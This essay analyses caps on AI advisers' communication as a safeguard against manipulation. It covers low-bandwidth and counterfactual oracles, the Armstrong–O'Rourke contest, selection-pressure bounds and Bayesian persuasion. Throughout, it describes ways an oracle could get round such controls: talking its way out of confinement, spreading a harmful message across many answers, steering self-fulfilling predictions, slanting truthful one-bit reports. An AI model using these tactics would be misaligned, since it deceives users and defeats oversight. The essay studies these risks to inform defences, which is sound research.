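# Low-bandwidth channels and interaction limits as protection for human judgment

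## How advice can manipulate, and what can be capped

An AI system that only gives advice still affects the world, because people act on what they read. If the system is capable and its aims differ from those of the person asking, it can use its advice to steer them. One family of proposed safeguards limits how much advice reaches the person by restricting the number of possible answers, the length of messages, the number of exchanges, or the length of the relationship between the person and the system. Each such limit is called a cap, and the AI system whose messages reach the person is called the adviser.

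The idea grew out of proposals for question-answering AI. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "Oracle AI" that acts only by answering questions. Such a system looks easier to control than one that can move money or run machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that answering questions only feels like a separate skill, and that some optimisation process always produces the answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would talk its way out of confinement if any available answer made that possible. One of their two remedies was the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only pick from a short list of permitted answers.

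The other motive was more hopeful. Nobody knows how to write down what people value, so some alignment researchers wanted people to work it out for themselves with AI help. The plan fails if the AI can corrupt the people it is meant to help. That worry led to the low-bandwidth overseer, a person who directs an AI system's work while seeing only inputs from a small, finite set.

Someone who eats meat but has begun to have doubts might ask an AI adviser to help decide whether it is wrong. No measurement settles the question, and the person wants a verdict they can stand behind. The adviser may lean towards one verdict before the conversation starts. Sometimes the lean is deliberate. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) describes AI persuaders that argue for eating less meat, tested on simulated people before studies with real ones. The lean can also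 come from training. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested a range of models on statements that discriminate against animals. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong, and they condemned the use of animals for meat least often, at 28%. Llama 3.3 70B called 52% of the statements wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 19% wrong. Newer models have replaced these, but advisers may still start from different positions without the person choosing between them knowing it.

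Short conversations seem to move people on questions like this. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards they reported weaker commitment to eating meat and weaker belief that it is necessary and natural, though they found it no less normal or nice. The study only compared attitudes before and after the conversation, so some of the shift may come from thinking about meat for a few minutes.

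In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale. They then discussed half of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. For the other half, as a control, they chatted with a neutral chatbot about non-moral matters. Where the first chatbot pushed for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Where it pushed for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

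The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The control scenarios averaged 5.4, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out in them. Teng and colleagues report that supplementary analyses rule out drift as the explanation. But the results don't show whether the chatbot manipulated these people or gave them good arguments.

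### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Nagging is manipulative even though people notice it. Anti-smoking campaigns use graphic pictures of diseased lungs to work on the emotions, but few people would call them manipulative for that reason alone. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that no definition will capture the idea.

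A rough definition of manipulation is enough for judging caps. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading a person or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, which is close to what the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. This definition describes how the influence works, so one can apply it to an AI system without settling whether the system has intentions. Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes as supplying relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeding only if they survive the person's own scrutiny. An adviser is persuading if it explains what biologists know about pain in fish, but manipulating if it invents a study or plays on the person's fear of losing their vegetarian friends.

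True facts selected to mislead are harder to classify. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her view. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she leaves them out to keep him from making it. Everything she tells him is true, and she believes her own conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission and never agreed to it.

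Similarly, an adviser convinced that eating meat is wrong might not mention the animals that die in crop harvests, because they think it would only confuse the person. This is manipulation under the definition above, since it leaves the person with a false picture of the evidence.

Breakey allows speakers one good excuse for leaving out an awkward fact, which is that they had little space and used it for the points they thought most telling. The excuse is weaker in long or repeated discussions, where they had plenty of time to mention the fact. A tight cap therefore gives every adviser this excuse, and the person being advised cannot tell whether a fact was left out for lack of room or on purpose.

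Current models mostly slant their advice in other ways. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, once with neutral instructions and once with an institutional goal such as raising enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but it did change their order and wording. Favourable facts appeared earlier, and a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Breakey's definition explicitly exempts putting one's best evidence first and framing an argument around it, so much of what these models do falls outside even his hard case.

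True but misleading statements are hard to spot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges labelled the tactics in persuasive conversations, and they agreed least about these statements (0.36 and 0.44 on two scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But persuaders used them without also making false statements in only 51 of 3,563 conversations.

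People who receive manipulative advice do not do well either. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 participants facing hypothetical choices. In the emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent with a hidden objective, against 12.8% with a neutral agent. Giving the manipulative agent a set of psychological tactics made little difference (41.5%). In these scenarios, about 86% of the people who talked to the manipulative agent without those tactics called it helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral agent.

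Caps are attractive mainly because they do not require anyone to recognise manipulation. A cap limits how much the adviser can send, whatever the content.

### Bits and bandwidth

A cap on how much an adviser can communicate is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two options, such as switching a lamp on or leaving it off. Two lamps allow four possible messages, three allow eight, and in general $k$ bits distinguish $2^k$ messages. Conversely, a choice from a list of $M$ permitted messages carries $\log_2 M$ bits. The channel is everything through which the adviser's messages reach the person, and its bandwidth in bits is $\log_2$ of the number of different messages it can carry.

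| What the adviser may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| A choice among 16 answers | 16 | 4 |
| A short phrase (five words from a vocabulary of 10,000) | $10^{20}$ | about 66 |
| A page of ordinary English (3,000 characters) | about $10^{900}$ | about 3,000 |

The last row needs a caveat because it uses Claude Shannon's old estimate that printed English carries about one bit per character, far less than the alphabet would allow, since much of English is predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used language models and reached a consistent figure of 3.7 bits per chunk of three or four characters. But in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that in many kinds of text the figure keeps falling as the preceding text grows to about 10,000 characters, because earlier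 text helps predict what comes next.

These estimates assume typical English, which an adviser with an agenda need not write. If every possible string is allowed, a message of 3,000 letters and spaces can carry about 14,000 bits. A cap meant to limit a clever adversary should use that larger number.

A bit count also doesn't measure how persuasive a message is. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory, set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and measured information by how many messages the sender could have chosen. A "yes" in reply to "Is eating meat wrong?" carries one bit. An adviser's choice between two thirty-page essays also carries one bit, provided the person being advised fixed both essays beforehand. If the adviser wrote them, the choices that went into the writing count as well.

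### What one can cap

The adviser's room for manoeuvre has several dimensions, and each has its own cap.

- A cap on the set of possible answers keeps out any message that the person, or someone they trust, has not examined in advance.
- Limiting the length of a message leaves less space to build up a misleading case or an emotional appeal.
- With fewer exchanges (an exchange being one message and one reply), the adviser has fewer chances to see which arguments land, adjust, and wear the person down.
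- A limit on the length of the relationship is there to stop trust from growing to the point where the person no longer checks anything.
- Restricting what the adviser learns about the person makes it harder to aim at that person's particular weak spots.

Different caps target different tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes continual nagging, which needs many exchanges but very few words. It also includes making someone doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. This probably depends more on a long acquaintance than on a long message.

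A cap on one dimension, such as the length of each answer, is also easy to get around through another, such as the number of answers. A yes/no answer carries one bit, but one a day for a year adds up to 365 bits, several times as many as the five-word phrase in the table. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point with two five-bit answers. Each comes from a list of 32 that someone has judged safe, but together they form one of 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

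Unlike the other caps, the cap on what the adviser learns restricts what flows from the person to the adviser. The evidence for it is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. They suggest that the experimenters may have defined personalisation differently.

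### The argument for caps

The case for all of these caps has the same skeleton:

1. Manipulation needs room: enough words, turns or time to mislead someone or to find and use a weakness.
2. Caps remove room.
3. Honest help needs less room than manipulation does.

If all three hold, some cap is tight enough to shut manipulation out and still loose enough to let the help through.

Caps reduce the room for manipulation almost by definition, as long as they cover the whole channel. An adviser limited to yes or no has 20 possible messages instead of two if it can also choose among ten noticeable delays before answering.

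Elaborate manipulation, such as talking a guard into releasing a confined system, plausibly requires more than a few bits, but swaying a verdict may not. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a moral dilemma swayed people even when no argument came with it. A bare recommendation between two options is a one-bit message. If the adviser's own leanings determined the recommendation and the person takes it as impartial, one bit is enough to mislead them. A one-bit cap can at most confine the damage to the two verdicts on offer.

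The contested premise is that honest help needs less room than manipulation. It looks reasonable when the help is a fact that the person can use or check, such as which of 16 suppliers has the lowest price. A manipulator may also need many words to overcome suspicion. But the person asking about meat wants to understand the question, so most of the help is in the reasons, and a fair set of reasons takes more space than a slanted one. In the scenarios that Giannouris and colleagues built, a balanced summary has to cover six facts, while a one-sided pitch needs only three. A limit of three facts would leave the pitch intact but force the honest adviser to drop half of what the person ought to weigh.

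## Letting an AI choose only from a short list of answers

The strictest limit lets an AI pick only one entry from a list that people wrote before asking. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle works this way. In their model, release from confinement earns the oracle the highest possible reward, so the list, $L$, must exclude every message that could get the oracle released.

People can draw up $L$ in two ways. They can read every candidate answer and keep the ones they judge safe, which works for 16 suppliers or for a yes and a no. Or they can estimate $K$, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permit every shorter message. The second method lets the oracle say much more, but nobody checks the individual answers. If $K$ is 20 bits, $L$ has $2^{20}-1$ entries, about a million, and their safety depends entirely on the estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating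 $K$.

For someone asking whether eating meat is wrong, the length rule doesn't help, since a one-bit verdict can already mislead them.

### The reward defines the question

The oracle also needs a reason to pick a useful entry. Armstrong and O'Rourke take a list of companies, with the implicit question of whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people act on the tip, and a week later they look up how the shares did. They then pay out a reward and end the episode:

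$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank of the named company $o$, counting the best performer as 1. The paper doesn't define $r(o)$, but the formula only makes sense if it is a rank. With 16 companies, naming the best one scores 1, naming the fourth-best scores 12/15 = 0.8, and naming the worst scores 0.

The list and the reward together define the question, so nobody has to put it to the oracle in words, but small changes to the reward can change the answer. Suppose one of the 16 companies is certain to come second, while another has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last. Naming the first company gives the oracle a reward of 14/15, or about 0.93, while naming the second gives it 0.6 on average. The oracle therefore names the first company, even though that company has no chance of being the best performer.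 People who want the likeliest winner should instead set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for any other place.

### Why a list that is safe once may not be safe twice

The reward has to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current answer and can't be increased by anything that happens after the episode. Otherwise a safe list offers little protection. If each answer carries $b$ bits and the shortest harmful message takes $h$ bits, a single answer is safe as long as $b < h$. But $n$ answers carry $nb$ bits, so once $n$ reaches $h/b$ the oracle can spread the harmful message across $n$ answers that are all on the list. An oracle with a long-run reward might well give poor stock tips for a few weeks to send such a message.

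Running several oracles can bring the danger back. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If people can check the first half on its own, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before the second one starts. If they can only judge the halves together, neither oracle has received its reward when people read the combined message, and both gain if that message leads people to release them. The design therefore suits questions that break into parts people can check one at a time.

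It is unclear whether anyone can build an oracle that pursues only an episodic reward. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, a reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers supply the reward, so in theory they can make it episodic and train the oracle on it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised a harder objection in the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to ask such oracles. He rejected the general argument that if manipulation earns no reward, the trained model won't manipulate. He said it depends on which model the training process actually finds. Another contestant, evhub, added that the usual training method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues one episode's reward from one that pursues reward across episodes.

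An episodic reward also doesn't prevent bias that arises without planning. An adviser whose training left it lenient about eating meat will tend to lean the same way on whether fish suffer, whether small farms are acceptable and whether one person's diet makes any difference. Even if each answer comes from a safe list and has its own episode, together they still give the person a slanted picture.

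### Answers that make themselves true

People act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can change the outcome it is about. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, money and effort fall away and 10% turns out to be right, but 90% would also turn out to be right if the oracle announced it. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which answer the oracle gives, so its choice decides the company's prospects. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this choice to steer outcomes.

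Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose answers don't depend on anyone hearing them, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving". Take the entry that would earn the most reward if the oracle stayed silent. The question meets the condition if the same entry still earns the most when the oracle speaks:

$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o'))$$

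Here $\varnothing$ stands for a blank answer. Suppose that, without any recommendation, shares in companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 4% and 1%, and that a recommendation gives the named company a fixed boost. The stock-picking formula then pays these rewards:

| Boost from a recommendation | Naming A | Naming B | Naming C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 percentage points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
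| 5 percentage points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the smallest boost, only A earns the full reward, so the question is top answer preserving. With a boost of two points, B also finishes first if the oracle names it, at 6% against A's 5%. With five points, any company the oracle names finishes first, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to name the company that was strongest to begin with. In one of Armstrong's sample questions in *Contest*, the programmer invests "discreetly", which would keep the boost small. Tips can also be self-defeating, a possibility Levmore (2026) considers in *Capital Markets and Oracles* for an oracle with real influence on the market. Buyers might bid the price up at once and leave no gain for anyone who comes later.

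Even if a prediction changes the outcome only slightly, that change can determine which prediction is accurate. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but, on hearing any prediction, gives one pound less than the amount predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Restricting the AI to a short list may not prevent this, since a list of £0, £1,000,000 and £2,000,000 still contains both extremes. Armstrong, who wrote the paper, thinks such donors are implausible and that most predictions change outcomes only a little. He expects large effects when a prediction suggests a new course of action, as when an owner hears that next year's profit will be zero and closes the company.

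*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may choose wording that makes the answer come true. A vetted list removes this way of influencing events, because people have already settled the wording.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the motive to manipulate without restricting the length of answers. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. In all other cases the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Since only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. But its answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. In a simulation with 26 fictional companies, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of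 what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company heading for a profit of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6 and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. Heitzig makes the general objection that, if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. Later proposals still use the approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train a predictor without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers.

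### When no event settles the answer

Some answers can't be scored by an objective measure such as a share price. If an oracle recommends one research project and people fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People's assessment of the two projects can be entirely subjective.

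In *Contest*, Armstrong simplifies this to a reward that the oracle earns if judges prefer its project to a random rival after a year. A project that ranks $r$-th on the list is better than $|L| - r$ of the other $|L| - 1$, so its chance of winning is $(|L| - r)/(|L| - 1)$, which is the stock-picking formula again. If the judges are consistent, the oracle has the same incentive as if they had funded and ranked every project, but they only pay for two.

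The judges may favour a project because they know the oracle chose it. One entry in *Contest* deals with this by keeping the oracle's ranking secret. A program picks three experiments at random, people run them, and experts rank the results before anyone compares their ranking with the oracle's.

None of this provides a way to check the answer to the meat question. If the list is "wrong" and "not wrong", nothing that happens over the next year will show which answer was right. The person could reward the adviser for matching whatever verdict they hold at the end of the year, but the adviser's answer can influence that verdict. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the person would settle on "wrong" without advice. Hearing "wrong" raises that only to 65%, since they already know the case for it. Hearing "not wrong" raises the chance of the opposite verdict from 45% to 75%, because it comes as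 a relief. The adviser therefore does best by answering "not wrong", even though it expected the person to settle on "wrong" without advice. If both answers were equally persuasive, the adviser would do best by giving the verdict the person was already more likely to reach.

Comparing the AI's verdict with a random one doesn't show whether the AI's verdict is right either. The person could live by each verdict for six months and then say which period went better, but their answer might only show which diet they enjoyed more.

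The comparison works better if the adviser recommends something to think about rather than a verdict. In a *Contest* entry called "Plan Criticism", people list possible problems with a plan, the oracle picks one, and they draw another at random. They think about both for a fixed time and reward the oracle if its pick was more useful to think about. Someone unsure about eating meat could have an adviser pick from a list of arguments in the same way, and still reach their own verdict. But an argument can feel illuminating without being good. Another contestant, who proposed a similar scheme for research, admitted that it rewards apparent rather than actual insight.

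A few contestants asked moral questions directly. One proposed asking "What is good?" and was told that people would already have to define good to score the AI's answer. Another proposed that a counterfactual oracle predict how a citizens' assembly would vote, such as the 99 randomly selected people who considered abortion in Ireland. The vote gives the oracle something definite to predict, but the contestant did not claim that society is always right. Bengio and colleagues accept a similar limit for their predictor, writing that even if moral claims are true or false, it is not guaranteed to converge on the moral truth.

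### What the question contest produced

In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. He warned that safety means people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. Nobody had a superintelligent oracle to try the entries on, and Armstrong judged them himself. The contest therefore shows what uses people could think of, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

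Armstrong reported in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) that two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. One was Plan Criticism, by William_S. In the other, Wei Dai proposed that an oracle name where to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in planning. Investigators would search there and reward the oracle according to how serious their findings were. Other entries would have the oracle identify the location of the worst bug in a program or the neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. In most of the workable entries, the oracle identifies something for people to check. This is valuable where searching is hard and checking is easy, but the oracle doesn't explain its answer.

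The crime entry is also low-bandwidth only in a loose sense. Coordinates anywhere on Earth, to the nearest ten metres, carry about 42 bits, more than eight times the five bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Nobody could vet every possible answer, so the protection comes from the fixed format and the search that follows.

People who wanted open-ended advice mostly failed to fit it into the format. One contestant asked which direction of work on AI safety was best, and was told that a low-bandwidth oracle can't answer such a question without a list of possible answers. For long texts, contestants turned to the counterfactual oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best ideas for this oracle had it predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, who also won the prize for this oracle, suggested having it predict the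 best future posts on a research forum.

A contestant called cousin_it won $150 for pointing out a flaw. If oracles' prediction periods overlap, a hostile AI in the future could pass messages back from one oracle to the next. The same discussion in *Contest* describes a milder version for short lists. Suppose people write a list of possible actions and ask the oracle which will have the best consequences, as judged afterwards. If one action would stop a hostile AI that would otherwise take over and give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle will recommend a different action. Following its recommendation can therefore be disastrous even if every entry on the list is harmless to read.

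### Who writes the list

In Wei Dai's version of that question, people write the list, which gives them much influence over the result. Suppose someone picks four positions on eating meat from ten that thoughtful people hold, and the adviser then picks one of the four. There are 210 possible lists, so choosing the list takes about 7.7 bits, while the adviser's pick takes 2. The list could be "wrong", "wrong except for fish", "wrong unless the animals lived well" and "wrong for anyone who can afford alternatives". Whichever answer the adviser freely chose, the person would hear that eating meat is at least mostly wrong.

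If the adviser also writes the list, it can choose from 840 combinations of list and answer, or about 9.7 bits, so the two-bit cap does little to limit the adviser. If the person writes the list, it holds only positions they have already thought of, and the adviser can't tell them about a better one. A friend or a teacher could write it instead, but then the person has to trust that author's view of which positions belong on it.

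A simple improvement is to add "none of these" as a fifth option. This raises the adviser's choice from 2 bits to about 2.3 and lets the adviser report that the list is missing something, though not what. The person could then read more widely, revise the list and ask again, and each new round would add another answer to the sequence.

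## How much influence fits into a few bits

A cap on bits works best against harmful messages that are rare. Some unusual string of words might stop a careful person from thinking clearly, but almost nothing people ordinarily write has that effect, so an adviser would have to search hard for it. A tight cap limits that search, but it does much less against an ordinary message sent at the wrong moment, such as a "yes" when the honest answer is "no".

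### Selection pressure

Christiano has suggested a way to measure how hard someone has searched for a message. Let $\mu(m)$ be the probability that an ordinary, well-meaning source produces the message $m$, and let $\eta(m)$ be the probability that the adviser sends it. The selection pressure in bits is

$$k = \max_m \log_2 \frac{\eta(m)}{\mu(m)}$$

An adviser that picks its favourite from 16 randomly drawn ordinary messages can't make any message more than 16 times as likely as it was before, so it exerts at most 4 bits. If an adviser exerts $k$ bits, one would have to draw about $2^k$ ordinary messages to get one like the adviser's.

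Christiano applied the measure to questions that people receive, and didn't use it to bound the risk from advice. But a bound follows directly from the definition. Since no ratio exceeds $2^k$, we have $\eta(m) \le 2^k \mu(m)$ for every message. Let $B$ be the set of harmful messages, and let $p$ be the chance that an ordinary message belongs to it. Adding up over $B$ gives

$$\eta(B) = \sum_{m \in B} \eta(m) \;\le\; 2^k \sum_{m \in B} \mu(m) = 2^k p$$

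Suppose that one ordinary message in 100 million is harmful, so $p = 10^{-8}$. (Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random questions contain no attack on a careful person, but not $10^{30}$.) With 4 bits of selection pressure, the chance of a harmful message is at most $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one in six million. The bound reaches 1 at about 26.6 bits and is uninformative beyond that. With 40 bits, it is about 11,000. An adviser choosing among $2^{40}$ ordinary drafts, about a trillion, would find around 11,000 harmful ones and could send any of them.

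The bound depends on a real limit on what the adviser can select, and a short list doesn't provide one if the adviser writes the entries. A fixed list written by people can also fail. If one of its 16 entries is harmful, a random pick is harmful with probability $p = 1/16$. The bound is then $16 \times 1/16 = 1$, and the adviser can choose the harmful entry every time. Drawing 16 fresh messages from an ordinary source is safer because the draw will almost never include a harmful one. An AI design called a quantilizer uses the same principle by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of ordinary actions, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before.

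Selection pressure also adds up over a series of messages. Seven choices of 4 bits each come to 28 bits, which is too many for the bound to help.

Another weakness is that the definition takes a maximum over all messages, so one very unlikely message can make the selection pressure infinite. This happens if an adviser sends ordinary messages but has a one-in-a-billion chance of sending something no ordinary source would ever produce. Christiano therefore mentions a smoothed version, which takes the least selection pressure of any distribution within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the adviser's. The bound then becomes $2^k p + \varepsilon$. He still expects someone to find a better definition.

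The most important assumption is that harm is rare to begin with, which isn't true of slanted writing about meat. If one ordinary passage in five is misleading, 2.3 bits of selection can be enough to make every message misleading. An adviser that searches 16 random passages for a misleading one will find one 97% of the time.

### A prosecutor's one-bit report

The selection bound also assumes that each message is harmful or harmless in itself, but the harm from a yes/no answer depends on when the adviser gives it.

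In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts.) The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask the witnesses. He must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

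Without a report, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get that result. A defendant who gets it is guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

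| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty, convicted | Innocent, convicted | Guilty, acquitted | Innocent, acquitted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Slanted one-bit report | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70% |
| Honest one-bit report | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100% |

The judge convicts 60 people even though she knows only 30 are guilty. She is right as often as she would have been with no report, because 30 wrongful convictions have replaced 30 wrongful acquittals. An honest report would have made her right every time and would also have used just one bit. Any cap on bits that blocks the slanted report in a single case therefore blocks the honest one too.

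The selection bound does not capture this. "Guilty" is an ordinary message, which an honest prosecutor would report for 30% of defendants. The prosecutor who slants the report gives it for 60%, so across all cases slanting only doubles the message's probability, which is one bit of selection pressure.

Something similar could happen to a person who asks an adviser which of ten kinds of seafood feel pain. They expect that three do, and they plan to stop eating any kind that has at least a 50% chance of feeling pain. An adviser that wants them to give up as much as possible can answer "yes" for the three that feel pain and for three that don't. The person then gives up six kinds and is wrong about three, the same number they would have been wrong about if they had never asked and had given up none.

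The prosecutor can't make the judge more suspicious on average. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs after the report must average out to the 30% she started with, and they do: $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Within that average, he can only choose how suspicious each report makes her. She already convicts at 50%, so he gains nothing by raising her suspicion higher, or by leaving her with any suspicion of the people she acquits. The judge can therefore be certain when the report says "innocent", but when it says "guilty" there is only a 50% chance that it's right. An adviser with this kind of slant is more reliable when giving the answer he would rather not give.

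This only works because her decision is all or nothing. If prison terms rose in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average term would be the same whatever the prosecutor did. Likewise, an adviser has more to gain from slanting its advice to someone who will either give up meat or carry on as before than to someone who cuts down in proportion to their doubts about eating it.

A stricter standard of proof protects the judge much better than a narrower channel. If a fraction $g$ of defendants are guilty and she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least $t$, the prosecutor can get at most $g/t$ of them convicted. With $g = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$, this is a third of defendants, including about three innocent people in every 100 defendants, and the judge is right 97% of the time, though the report still carries only one bit. But she must also acquit defendants who are 80% likely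 to be guilty. The prosecutor can also adjust his report if he knows how strict she is. Robertson studied a judge who dreads convicting the innocent, and found that the prosecutor gains even when this aversion is extreme, provided he doesn't underestimate it. If he designs his report for a judge who convicts at 50% and meets one who requires 90%, he wins no convictions.

### Decisions with more than two options

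Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender never needs to do more than recommend an action, because two messages that lead to the same action can always be merged into one. So for a yes/no decision, a sender can do as well with one bit as with unlimited communication.

Aybas and Turkel (2021), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, which they revised in 2026, work out what happens when there are fewer messages than actions. Let $V(M)$ be the best average payoff the sender can get with $M$ messages, counting its worst outcome as zero. The cap makes no difference once $M$ reaches the number of possible actions or the number of possible states of the world, whichever is smaller. Below that point, an extra message can help the sender, but only by so much:

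$$V(M+1) - V(M) \;\le\; \frac{2}{M-1}\,V(M) \qquad (M \ge 2)$$

A third message can at most triple the sender's payoff, while a seventeenth can add at most about 13%. To prove this, we can arrange the $M+1$ messages of the best scheme in a ring and merge two neighbours into one. There are $M+1$ ways to do this, and each message is left unmerged in $M-1$ of them. On average, a merged scheme therefore keeps at least $(M-1)/(M+1)$ of the original payoff, and the best scheme with $M$ messages does at least as well.

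When a decision has many options, a cap can weaken the adviser a lot. Suppose someone thinks that one of four changes to their diet may be right: going vegan (30%), going vegetarian (25%), eating fish but no meat (20%) or buying only from small farms (15%). There is a 10% chance that none of them is. The person will make a change only if they are at least 80% sure that it is the right one. The adviser belongs to a company that sells meal plans for all four diets, so it wants them to make any change at all. The formula that Aybas and Turkel derive for decisions of this kind gives these results:

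| Messages available | Bits | Chance that the person changes diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 4 or more | 2 or more | 100% |

With two messages, the adviser can recommend going vegan or recommend nothing. It recommends going vegan whenever that is right, and in as many other cases as it can without the person's confidence in the recommendation falling below 80%. It therefore recommends going vegan in $0.30/0.80 = 37.5\%$ of cases. With three messages, it can do the same for going vegetarian. With four, it no longer needs a message that leaves the person's diet unchanged.

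The tighter caps therefore reduce the adviser's influence, but they don't make its advice more useful. Someone who insists on being 80% sure before changing presumably thinks a wrong change is four times as bad as a right one is good. At exactly 80%, they expect to do no better by changing than by carrying on as before. With two or three messages, the adviser always leaves them exactly 80% sure, so they gain nothing from having asked. With four messages, the adviser can leave them up to 90% sure without giving anything up. In this example, loosening the cap can help both of them.

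However, an example in the original version of Aybas and Turkel's paper shows that limiting the number of messages can help the audience. A politician chooses which advertisement to show to voters, of whom 65% oppose the politician's ideology, 10% weakly agree with it and 25% strongly agree, though voters don't know beforehand which group they belong to. With three advertisements, the politician gets a click or a donation from 52.5% of voters, and a third of those voters are opponents. With two, the share falls to 37%, and only about 7% of those voters are opponents. Voters who care enough about knowing where they stand are better off when the politician has fewer advertisements. If the politician and the voters wanted the same thing, the voters would never gain from such a limit.

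The 2026 version has no general theorem about whether caps help the person receiving the advice. It remarks that a sender who stops exactly at the threshold says too little about unlikely risks, and that more disclosure might be better for society.

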